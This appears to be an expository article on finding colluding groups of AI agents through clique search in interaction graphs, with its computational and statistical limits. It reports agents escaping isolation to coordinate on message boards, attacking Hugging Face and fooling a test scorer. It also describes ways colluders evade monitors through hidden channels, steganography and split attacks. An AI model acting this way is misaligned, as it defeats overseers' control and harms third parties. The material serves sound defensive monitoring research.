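# Detecting colluding groups of AI agents by finding cliques in their interaction graph, and the limits set by NP-hardness

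## Collusion, graphs and hard problems: the background

Clique finding searches a large population of AI agents for groups that work together when they should not. A monitor, either a program or a team of people with access to the agents' records, draws a graph with one point for each agent and a line between two agents when they exchange messages or behave alike by some stated rule. It then searches the graph for cliques, which are groups in which every agent has a line to every other. Luce and Perry gave the word "clique" this meaning in 1949, when they used graphs to study groups of people who all know one another. Finding the largest clique has since become a standard example of a hard problem in computer science, so there is reason to doubt that such a monitor could handle more than a few dozen agents.

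### Agents and collusion

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, take actions on the web or hand part of its task to another agent. When two or more agents interact, they form a multi-agent system. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that the agents may hold private information, may or may not share objectives, and may adapt to each other over time.

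Collusion is harder to define. In economics and law, it generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and the usual example is firms keeping prices high together. Bengio and colleagues use a similar definition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion more broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. One of their reasons is that intent to collude is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. Another is that the usual definitions assume parties who would otherwise compete, whereas AI agents whose interests already align can cooperate in ways nobody wanted.

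Other definitions are looser in different ways. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose and colleagues, 2026) discusses one by Foxabbott and colleagues that requires a victim but neither secrecy nor intent, on the grounds that the harm exists either way. In *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, a coalition colludes when it coordinates to steer the whole system away from the objective its designers set.

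Whether the definition of collusion requires secrecy matters, because a definition that does might exclude the best-documented case. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another during a test of hacking skill, began to communicate on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established from the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. (Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI agents had also turned a wiki site into a message board.) The agents tried to fool the test's automated scorer, but they rarely showed any wish to hide from people. The essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like*, published on the forum LessWrong, emphasises this point,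 and its author has never heard anyone use it to deny that the agents colluded. By contrast, people don't say that friends who secretly plan a surprise party "collude", except perhaps when the guest of honour hates the party.

Collusion is cooperation among agents toward an end that the people responsible for them did not intend or allow. This definition seems to match how people use the word, and it suits the purposes of a monitor. The colluding agents form a ring, where *k* is the number of agents in the ring and *n* is the number of all agents being monitored. However, a record of who interacted with whom may not show what the people responsible intended or allowed.

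### Why look at relations between agents

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact in use. Checking one agent at a time can miss collusion because, as Mohsin and Rahman (2026) state in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, every message can look fine when only the overall pattern reveals the collusion. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes a test built on this difficulty. Two agents play blackjack on the same side. One counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell its teammate to raise the bets when the remaining deck favours the player. The agents invent a new code before each game. A remark about the weather and a large bet are each harmless alone, so any evidence of collusion lies in the connection between them, with one following the other.

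The same problem arises when agents divide up a harmful task. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. A search for groups is supposed to supply that knowledge.

Agents can also collude without leaving suspicious messages. From 2017 on, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices using data such as past prices and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found this raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers, and they take the finding as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. The stations' software may not have exchanged any messages, so the rule for drawing a line between two agents can refer to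 similar behaviour as well as to communication.

Contact between agents is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes communication between agents as "not inherently problematic". Mohsin and Rahman include agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel among the innocent groups that a monitor should not flag.

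### Graphs and cliques

A graph consists of vertices and edges, where each edge joins two vertices, called neighbours. In an interaction graph, the vertices are agents, and an edge joins two agents that communicate or behave alike by the stated rule. These edges have no direction, so if A is a neighbour of B, then B is a neighbour of A, even if A sent all the messages.

An example interaction graph has eight agents, A to H, and eleven edges: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, DE, DF, EF, FG and GH. Agents A, B, C and D are a colluding ring. Agents D, E and F are a team doing legitimate work, so D belongs to both groups. Agent G interacts with F and H, and H interacts only with G.

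A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. The ring ABCD is a clique, since its four agents make six pairs and all six are on the list of edges. A clique is maximal if no other vertex can be added to it so that the result is still a clique. ABC is a clique but not a maximal one, because D can be added. The maximal cliques in the example are ABCD, DEF, FG and GH. A maximum clique is a clique of the largest size in the graph, which here is ABCD, with four members. Every maximum clique is maximal, but a maximal clique can be very small. GH is maximal with only two members, because no other agent is a neighbour of both G and H.

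The example also shows that a clique captures the links among an agent's neighbours, which a count of neighbours misses. Agent D, which is in the ring, has the most neighbours, with five. But F, which is honest, has three (D, E and G), as many as ring members A, B and C. A's neighbours B, C and D are all neighbours of one another, while among F's neighbours only D and E share an edge.

### How the work grows

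With eight agents, anyone can find the ring by eye. A program could also find it by checking every possible set of agents and keeping the largest clique. Eight agents form 2⁸ = 256 sets, including the empty set, and a computer can check these almost instantly. But each additional agent doubles the number of sets.

The table compares this growth with that of a method that needs *n*³ steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

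| Agents (*n*) | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | less than a microsecond | less than a microsecond |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | about 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,200 | 1.7 seconds | a number of years with 345 digits |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, in steps. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like *c*ⁿ for some constant *c* above 1, such as 2ⁿ. For a population the size of the one on the July message board, a polynomial-time algorithm would finish in a couple of seconds, while an exponential-time one would not finish in any practical amount of time. A faster computer hardly helps, since a thousandfold increase in speed lets a 2ⁿ algorithm handle only about ten more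 agents in the same time.

Polynomial time is only a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes *n*²⁰ steps is polynomial, but on 100 agents it would need 10⁴⁰ steps, more than the exponential method in the table. Exponential methods can be practical when *n* is small.

### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of three agents is in P, because a program can check every set of three, and *n* agents form fewer than *n*³ such sets.

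NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of *k* agents is in NP, because a list of the members is such a proof. To check that 700 given agents form a clique, a program only has to look up 244,650 pairs, but finding those agents may take far more work. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that P = NP, but most computer scientists expect that the two classes differ.

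A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding a maximum clique is NP-hard, which follows from a reduction that Richard Karp published in 1972. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a maximum clique in polynomial time on every graph.

A monitor could accept a large clique instead of the largest one. An algorithm's approximation factor is how many times smaller than the best solution its answer can be in the worst case. An algorithm with a factor of 2 always returns a clique at least half as large as the maximum. In the example, GH would meet this requirement exactly, since it has two agents and the largest clique, ABCD, has four. But GH would be useless to the monitor because neither G nor H is in the ring.

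The words "on every graph" and "in the worst case" matter in these definitions. NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must be both fast and correct on all inputs, including graphs that no group of agents has ever produced. It does not imply that every graph is difficult, or even that most are. Suppose a company's agents work in separate teams, and each agent talks to everyone in its own team and nobody outside it. A program can then find all the maximal cliques in little more time than it takes to read the list of edges, even with a million agents. Whether a monitor can solve the problem in practice therefore depends on the structure of the graphs it meets.

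The method can also fail for reasons other than computation. A monitor that relies on cliques needs answers to three questions.

The ring in the example forms a clique only because the monitor has recorded all six edges. If A and B coordinate only through C, or through a channel the monitor cannot observe, the edge AB is missing. The ring then splits into two overlapping cliques, ACD and BCD, neither larger than the honest team DEF.

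NP-hardness affects whether the monitor can find the clique, as do the size of the colluding group, the number of edges in the graph and how much innocent agents interact by chance.

Finding a clique doesn't prove collusion, because honest agents that work together can form one too. The honest team DEF is as fully connected as the ring, and would still be if it had thirty members instead of three. The eleven edges don't show which of the two groups had permission to work together.

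## Turning agents' records into a graph

The example with eight agents started from a finished list of edges, but a real monitor starts from logs of what the agents sent, opened and did. It needs a rule for when to draw an edge between two agents. The rule can use messages, objects that both agents accessed, correlated actions or the models' internal states. Each choice needs different data and misses different colluding groups.

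### Messages

The simplest rule draws an edge between two agents when one has sent the other a message. It needs a log with the sender, recipient and time of every message. The monitor can make the rule stricter, for instance by requiring messages in both directions or at least ten in a day. Some systems log much more. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a framework for detecting anomalies in groups of agents, includes tools as well as agents as vertices, and labels each edge with a timestamp and the content of the message or tool call.

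The simple rule fails in a group chat. If five agents post in a channel that all of them read, every pair has exchanged messages, so the graph is a clique of five whatever the agents discuss. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor agent that labels each message as support, a question or plain information, and adds up the labels over several rounds. To find agents that fake a consensus by endorsing one another, the auditor searches only the support edges.

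A monitor can't draw edges for channels it doesn't record. In the simulated committees of Mohsin and Rahman, colluders had an unmonitored private channel. In 57% of their attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the ring's preferred option before the vote, so even an auditor that labelled every public message correctly would have found no colluder backing it. Agents can also hide information inside ordinary-looking text. The monitor then draws an edge, but it looks just like the edge between two honest colleagues.

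### The same object at about the same time

Agents that never message each other can still be linked if they use the same file, web page or code repository. The most developed version of this idea comes from research on coordinated social media accounts. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) joins two accounts when both repost the same post within the same time window. The edge's weight is the number of different posts that both accounts reposted in that window. The rule needs only a list of who acted on what and when, so it works even if the monitor can't read any messages.

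The length of the window determines which groups show up. Panayiotou and colleagues tried seven lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 influence campaigns whose accounts were already known. With very short windows, groups made up mostly of campaign accounts included almost no other accounts. Such groups appeared in more than 80% of the short windows in two campaigns, but hardly ever in two others. Longer windows caught the slower campaigns but also mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content. If a ring's speed is unknown, a monitor probably has to try several window lengths.

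Windows with fixed boundaries can also separate related actions. If each window lasts an hour and two agents edit a file 20 minutes apart, there is a 1/3 probability that a boundary falls between the edits and the monitor misses the connection. Averaged over all gaps between zero and an hour, the probability is 1/2. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) gives the same figure, with fixed windows losing half of the edges when actions are spread evenly over time. A sliding window avoids this, but if all *N* actions fall inside one window, the program has to make on the order of *N*² comparisons. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, describes another option, which is to open a new window whenever a relevant action occurs.

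In practice the boundaries may matter less than this suggests. Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlapping windows hardly improved detection. They note, however, that their method merges neighbouring windows before it looks for groups, which may hide some of the benefit. Boundaries also matter less when agents act together repeatedly. If two agents do so ten times and each occasion has an independent 1/2 chance of being split by a boundary, all ten are split in only 1 of 1,024 cases.

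This kind of edge misses rings whose members divide the work so that no two of them touch the same object. If the log contains only edits, it also misses agents that only read.

### Correlated actions

The German petrol stations' prices could move together without messages or a shared object. To detect this, a monitor can record each agent's behaviour as a series of numbers, measure how closely each pair of series moves together, and draw an edge between two agents when their series are similar enough.

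Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, did this for 500 American stocks over 748 trading days. From each stock's daily return they subtracted the average return of all 500. They then marked the stock as up or down if the remainder was larger than its usual movement over the previous 20 days, and counted the days on which each pair of stocks was in the same state. Without the subtraction, nearly all stocks would seem to move together whenever the market did. A monitor of petrol prices could use the same step to remove changes in the price of oil, but this would also hide a cartel that included every station.

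The rule needs long records of comparable actions, and it works badly when ring members play different roles. But Tumminello and colleagues found links between stocks that moved in opposite directions, which made up 10% of the links in their strictest network. So the rule can link colluders that behave differently, as long as the pattern repeats. The two blackjack agents described earlier are harder to catch because their code changes from game to game.

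Honest agents can also behave alike without any contact. Two copies of one model, given similar tasks, will often make the same choices. *More than Independent* (2026) tests copies of a model that can collude through a shared wiki that has no search, page list or list of recent changes. The copies can still end up on the same page if it is the obvious one to try. Pages with many earlier posts then attract further collusion, because each reader can see what the others did. Similar choices can therefore be harmless, or they can be how a colluding group forms.

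### Information shared between internal states

A company that runs its own models can look inside them. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, build a graph from the agents' hidden states, which are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. The weight of an edge is the mutual information between two agents' hidden states, which measures how much knowing one state reduces the uncertainty about the other:

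I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is the entropy, or average uncertainty. If X and Y are both the result of the same fair coin toss, then H(X), H(Y) and H(X, Y) are all 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If they are the results of two separate tosses, H(X, Y) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0.

The method needs access to the models' activations and many samples from each agent. In experiments with small networks, Berg and colleagues sampled 150 episodes, sorted each neuron's activity into eight bins and averaged the mutual information over randomly chosen pairs of neurons. Each pair has 64 possible combinations of bins, and 150 samples can't spread evenly over them. The estimate is therefore usually a little above zero even for two unrelated agents, so a monitor can't draw an edge wherever the estimate is positive.

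A shared input can make unrelated agents look connected. Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents in three groups, with each agent learning separately to copy a fixed function shared by its group. The agents had no contact, yet members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. The mutual information showed no groups when each agent received its own random inputs, but it clearly showed all three when every agent received the same inputs. Deployed agents often read the same documents or web pages, so a monitor that only watches them may well find spurious groups like these.

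Shared instructions could have a similar effect. Mohsin and Rahman found that detectors based on internal states mostly detect that an agent was told to collude, whether or not it decided to. Two agents that received the same instruction and both refused it might therefore be joined by an edge.

Measuring agents in pairs can also miss a connection among three. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 at random, and C chooses 0 if their choices match and 1 if they differ. Any two of the choices are independent, so every pair has zero mutual information, even though any two choices determine the third.

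### From a similarity to an edge

Shared objects, correlated actions and internal states can each be used to compute a number for every pair of agents, and the monitor has to decide how large that number must be to draw an edge. Suppose four agents have these correlations: AB 0.92, AC 0.81, BC 0.78, CD 0.62, AD 0.55 and BD 0.40. With a threshold of 0.9, the graph has the single edge AB. A threshold of 0.7 gives the clique ABC, and 0.5 adds a second, overlapping clique, ACD. At 0.4 all four agents form one clique, so the choice of threshold alone can change the suspected ring from two agents to four.

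*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) shows the same effect in real data. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5 produced larger and larger "coordinated" groups. A threshold that suited one type of action could also be too strict for another.

A fixed threshold also treats busy agents unfairly, because they overlap more by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares two pairs of accounts from a Cuban influence campaign, both with a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used. This was surprisingly high for the less active pair, but lower than chance would usually produce for the more active pair. In the paper's model of chance, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to over 0.9 when each has used 500.

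A better rule asks how likely the overlap would be if the two agents had nothing to do with each other. This probability is the *p*-value, and the assumptions behind it are the null model. Tumminello and colleagues use a null model in which each agent picks its objects at random. If there are *N* pages and the agents visited *a* and *b* of them, the probability that they share exactly *x* pages is

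C(*a*, *x*) · C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *x*) / C(*N*, *b*)

where C(*m*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *m*. Suppose two agents share four pages out of 100. If each visited ten pages, the probability of sharing at least four is 0.8%, so the overlap is suspicious. If each visited 20, the probability is 61%, and the same four pages mean nothing.

Testing many pairs also produces many false edges. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and if the monitor draws an edge whenever the *p*-value is below 1%, about 1% of unrelated pairs will get an edge by chance. The table shows how many false edges to expect if none of the agents are related.

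| Error rate for each pair | False edges expected | False neighbours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,975 | 50 |
| 1% | 4,995 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1 |
| 0.000002% | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

A ring of ten agents has only 45 edges. At an error rate of 1%, false edges would outnumber them by more than 100 to one. The ring may still be detectable because its edges all connect the same ten agents, while the false ones are scattered across the graph. However, scattered edges sometimes form cliques too.

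The last row of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 1% by 499,500 gives 0.000002%, which keeps the chance of any false edge in the whole graph to at most 1%. When Tumminello and colleagues linked films that shared actors, the correction cut the number of links from 2.9 million to about 29,000, or 1% of the original. Some of the lost links were surely real, and losing a real edge can break up a clique.

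A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those the monitor keeps. Its threshold loosens as more pairs pass the test. If the 45 pairs in the ring all have tiny *p*-values, the threshold becomes 45 times Bonferroni's, so the monitor can more easily keep a somewhat weaker edge. In the film data this method kept 7% of the links. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) recommends choosing between the two methods by whether a false edge or a missed one would be worse. Some false edges are probably acceptable if a human reviews the cliques the monitor finds.

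A monitor that estimates *p*-values by shuffling its records needs about 50 million shuffles to use the strict threshold of 0.000002%, because the smallest *p*-value it can report with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1). Silva and colleagues used 100,000 random draws, which can't give a *p*-value below about 0.001%. Among 1,000 agents, a threshold at that level would let through about five false edges.

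A monitor may also want to combine several kinds of evidence. Silva and colleagues compute separate *p*-values for shared posts, hashtags and links, and either take the smallest or multiply them. Multiplying helps flag pairs that look mildly suspicious in several ways, but they point out that the product is not itself a *p*-value. For example, two values of 0.05 multiply to 0.0025, but two independent tests on unrelated agents give a product that small about 1.7% of the time, rather than 0.25%.

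### Why every page becomes a clique

A record of which agents visited which pages is a bipartite graph, with agents and pages as its two kinds of vertices and each edge joining an agent to a page it visited. The monitor can turn this into a graph of agents alone by joining two agents whenever they visited the same page. This step, called projection, automatically creates cliques. If A, B and C all visited one page, the projection contains the edges AB, AC and BC, even if the visits were months apart. In general, as *The role of bipartite structure in R&D collaboration networks* (2019) explains, a page with *d* visitors becomes a clique of *d* agents, with *d*(*d* − 1)/2 edges.

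Projection produces cliques in any field that uses it. In a graph of Norwegian company directors, discussed in *Triadic closure in two-mode networks* (2010), all directors on the same board form a clique. That may suit a study of directors, since board members do meet, but visitors to the same web page may not know that the others exist. *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) found that in some real datasets, projection alone explains much of the tendency of a vertex's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, which is the pattern a clique search looks for.

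A time window reduces the problem, but a popular page can still have many visitors in an hour. Another remedy is to give rare pages more weight. Silva and colleagues multiply each use of an item by ln(1 + *N*/*m*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *m* is the number that used the item. Among 3,103 agents, a page with 342 visitors gets a weight of 2.3 and a page with ten visitors gets 5.7. Comparing two agents squares this weight, so the rarer page adds about six times as much to their similarity before the final scaling. However, Silva and colleagues discard items that fewer than ten accounts used, so a private page used only by a ring of eight agents would not count.

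The null model can also account for page popularity. The simplest way is to list every visit as a pair of agent and page, then shuffle the pages among the pairs. This preserves each agent's number of visits and each page's popularity, but removes any agreement between agents about where to go. By contrast, the formula with 100 pages treats all pages as equally popular. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) compares four null models that preserve different amounts of this information, and finds that they keep different edges. It also shows that the formula's error in the expected overlap depends mainly on how uneven the pages' popularity is, at least when visits are sparse. When a few pages attract a large share of the visits, the formula underestimates how often unrelated agents visit the same page.

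### The wiki incident

In May and June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a small German wiki as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research questions, and their developers had meant them only to read the internet, not write to it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki), which made the incident public on 4 September, reported that the agents asked each other for answers, pooled results and left about 18,000 posts, most of them on this wiki. A volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting them. OpenAI later confirmed the incident and described it as a case of misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

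Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the public data from the incident, which contain 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages under 3,103 agent names. These data have limits as the basis for a graph. Each vertex is a name an agent chose, and one agent could have used several. The log records who wrote on a page but not who read it. The investigators also removed all ordinary human traffic except the moderators' deletions, so there are no innocent users to compare the agents with.

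Murtuza counted 2,327 revisions of the wiki's front page by 342 agents. If a monitor used projection to join all agents that had ever edited the same page, the front page alone would produce a clique of 342 agents with 342 × 341 / 2 = 58,311 edges. The agents were using the wiki to collude, but this clique would not be evidence of it, because 342 strangers correcting typos would produce the same one. The moderator restored the front page at least nine times, so some of the 342 may never have seen anything the others wrote there.

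Murtuza used a permutation test to check whether different agents edited the same page close together more often than chance would predict. The test counted pairs of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours of each other by different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times and recounted after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the agents seem to have coordinated.

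The first version of the test seemed to show just that, but the program had already thrown out every pair in which both revisions came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent, so the real data had to score 100%, while each shuffle put the same name on both sides of some pairs and scored lower. The resulting *p*-value of 0.0005 (1/2,001) is the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

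A small case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose agents A and B each make three edits across two pages, with A, A and B editing one page and B, B and A editing the other. Each page has three pairs of edits, and four of the six pairs are cross-agent. There are 20 ways to distribute three As and three Bs over the six edits, and 18 of them give four cross-agent pairs. The *p*-value is 18/20, or 0.9, so there is no sign of coordination. Now suppose the program throws out the two same-agent pairs before the test. Only two of the 20 arrangements make all four remaining pairs cross-agent, so the *p*-value falls to 0.1. This drop comes entirely from throwing out those pairs, and with thousands of edits the *p*-value would fall to almost zero.

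In the corrected version, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at who had made the revisions. This version covered the 606 agents with at least five edits and left out eight very busy pages, including the front page. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were cross-agent. The test was two-sided, so it could detect an unusually low count as well as an unusually high one. It gave a *p*-value of 0.001, again the smallest possible, but in the opposite direction from the first result. The same agent edited a page repeatedly within a day more often than chance would predict, probably because agents often made several edits in a row to a page they were building.

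This result doesn't rule out collusion. Murtuza found messages between agents in 4,320 revisions, nearly a third of those analysed. The test was also poorly suited to finding coordination. If all 606 agents had edited equally often, about 99.8% of the pairs would be cross-agent after a random shuffle, which leaves almost no room for a higher count. Shuffling individual revisions also breaks up each agent's runs of edits, so the real data will contain more same-agent pairs than the shuffled data even if every agent works alone. Murtuza suggests a stricter permutation test that keeps more of the data's structure.

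When Murtuza put the eight busy pages back, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513 and the cross-agent share rose to 95.17%. Those eight pages, out of 2,655, supplied 95% of the pairs. A monitor that included them would mostly measure those pages' popularity.

Leaving out busy pages is risky because a message board is itself a busy page. Murtuza at first removed the eight pages from the whole analysis, then realised that the front page was central to the incident and restored it everywhere except in the statistics it would distort. A null model that allows for popularity doesn't fully solve this problem, because if the members of a ring met only on the front page, their overlap would be unsurprising and the graph might have no edges between them.

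To connect agents that meet on a busy page, a monitor probably has to read what they wrote there. Murtuza found 3,592 revisions signed with an agent's name and 656 containing an @-mention, which usually names the agent a message is for. Some of these mentions may be parts of web addresses. The rest would let a monitor draw edges only between agents that addressed one another, instead of between all 342 visitors.

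## Whether a colluding group forms a clique

Searching for cliques is a good way to find rings only if rings usually form cliques and honest groups usually don't. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Agents that collude must coordinate.
2. Their coordination leaves a trace in the monitor's records.
3. The trace appears between every pair of agents in the ring.
4. Innocent agents seldom show such a trace between every pair.

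Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a ring will appear in the graph as a clique. Premise 4 lets the monitor infer a ring from a clique.

*A method of matrix analysis of group structure* (Luce and Perry, 1949) used cliques to analyse diagrams of ties within groups of people. *Clique Relaxation Models in Social Network Analysis* (Pattillo, Youssef and Butenko, 2012) quotes a definition of a social clique as "an exclusive circle of people with a common purpose". A clique in a graph need not be exclusive, as agent D in the earlier example shows, and its members need not share a purpose.

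### Colluders must coordinate

One objection is that agents can reach a collusive result without agreeing on anything. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had language models set prices for two or three competing firms over 300 rounds. Each model was told only its own and its rivals' previous prices and its profit so far. Lee and Park scored the firms' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the most the firms could earn as a single monopoly. With three firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.36, GPT-5 0.27 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.19.

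Agents can match each other's choices without any contact. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and people open questions, such as to name a city, and rewarded pairs that gave the same answer. Two copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people.

One could reply that both cases involve coordination in a loose sense, since the pricing agents react to each other's prices and each copy tries to guess what the other will choose. Collusion, defined as cooperation toward an unapproved end, requires no more than this. But agents can coordinate in this sense without sending messages, so a graph built from messages may have no edges between the colluders.

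Agents that share a goal from training are a harder case. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal directly into the weights of some committee members, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. Agents like these might push for the same outcome without agreeing to. If each would do the same thing alone, it's debatable whether they are cooperating, though someone monitoring them would presumably still want to find them.

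### Coordination leaves a trace

A monitor can miss coordination because it doesn't record the right channel or can't interpret the messages. Different records of the same agents can also disagree. *Colosseum* gave two members of a team a secret channel and compared the results with those of teams without one. It measured whether the pair gained an advantage over their teammates, and an AI judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

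When nobody told the pair to collude, they gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models tested, but the judge's rating rose by a point or more with only two. When the pair were told to maximise their own joint reward, they gained an advantage with 15 models, and the rating rose by a point or more with 15. The gains with 11 models are weak evidence of hidden collusion, since roughly half the models would show some gain by chance if the channel made no difference. *Colosseum* also found the opposite mismatch, in which agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose non-collusive actions.

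A monitor can combine edges based on messages with edges based on actions. However, *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor already knows which agents are in the coalition. A monitor without that knowledge has to compare every pair of agents, and each extra rule for drawing edges adds false edges. The premise that a colluding group forms a clique is plausible for a monitor with broad records, but not for one that keeps a single log.

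### The trace appears between every pair

The premise that a colluding group forms a clique is the weakest, because many ordinary ways of organising a group violate it. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how robust groups of agents are to injected bias, includes two such layouts among its five-agent teams. In a star, a central agent exchanges information with the other four. In a chain, each agent sees only the decision and justification of the agent before it. A clique of five agents needs ten edges, but the star and the chain each have only four. If either team colluded, a search of its message graph would find no clique larger than two agents.

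On the July message board, edges based on task assignments would form something like a set of overlapping stars rather than a single star. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of all task assignments during its active periods, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

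Direct messages could not have made the whole group a clique either. The roughly 1,200 agents form about 720,000 pairs, and they posted a little over 70,000 messages and files. If each was meant for one agent, they could have linked at most about a tenth of the pairs. A rule that links all users of the board would make the group a clique, but only because projection links all users of any shared page.

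In the pricing experiment, more collusion did not mean more edges. Lee and Park drew an edge from one firm to another when the first firm's past prices helped predict the second's next price. With GPT-5, all six possible edges were present in five of six runs, so the three firms formed a clique. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded more, but most of its runs produced what Lee and Park call a star. The run they show in detail had only one of the six edges. Even that edge could be due to chance, because six tests at the 5% level would give at least one false edge about a quarter of the time.

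A colluding group can form a clique even if its members don't all message each other, provided the monitor bases edges on shared behaviour instead of messages. If the outer agents in a star all follow the same orders, they may open the same files or take similar actions, and then every pair gets an edge. If each agent in a chain copies the decision of the one before it, they all make the same decision. This approach doesn't help when the members have different jobs.

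The monitor could also join any two agents that have a neighbour in common. This turns every star into a clique, since the outer agents have the centre as a common neighbour. But in the example graph it would put A, B, C, D, E and F into one clique, because the other five are neighbours of D. The monitor would then suspect two honest agents along with the ring.

### When one edge is missing

Even when all the members of a ring deal with one another, they don't form a clique if the graph is missing one of the edges between them. For example, if the edge AC is missing from the ring ABCD, the largest cliques left are the triangles ABD and BCD. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) criticises the definition of a clique because it excludes a group that lacks only one internal edge, even though such a group is extremely cohesive.

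Larger colluding rings are less likely to appear as complete cliques because they have more pairs whose edges the monitor can miss. If the monitor records each edge independently with 95% probability, a ring of four appears as a complete clique 74% of the time, a ring of ten 10% of the time and a ring of 20 only 0.006% of the time. In practice, the missing edges may be concentrated around a few agents, which leaves more of the clique intact. For example, if one agent's log is lost, the other members still form a clique.

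Pattillo and colleagues cite errors in the data as one reason to use definitions looser than a clique. Three of these definitions still accept ABCD when the edge AC is missing. The *k* in "*k*-plex" and "*k*-core" is a parameter of the definition, not the size of the ring.

A ***k*-plex** is a set of *s* vertices in which each vertex has at least *s* − *k* neighbours within the set. A vertex isn't its own neighbour, so a 1-plex is a clique, and in a 2-plex each agent may lack an edge to one other member. Without AC, agents A and C each have two neighbours in the ring, which meets the minimum of 4 − 2, so ABCD is a 2-plex. Seidman and Foster introduced the *k*-plex in 1978, according to *Structural Cohesion* (2015).

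A **quasi-clique** is a set in which the share of pairs joined by an edge, called the density, is at least a chosen number γ. ABCD now has five of its six possible edges, so its density is 5/6, or about 0.83, and it is a quasi-clique for any γ up to 5/6. *Efficient Computation of Maximum Flexi-Clique in Networks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stricter version, in which every vertex must have at least γ(*s* − 1) neighbours in a set of *s* vertices. With γ = 5/6, each agent would need three neighbours, so A and C would fail. ABCD meets the stricter definition only if γ is at most 2/3.

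A ***k*-core** is the largest set in which every vertex has at least *k* neighbours within the set. Before the deletion, the 3-core of the example graph is ABCD, and afterwards there is no 3-core. ABCD still meets the condition for *k* = 2, but the larger set ABCDEF does too, so the 2-core combines the ring with the honest team.

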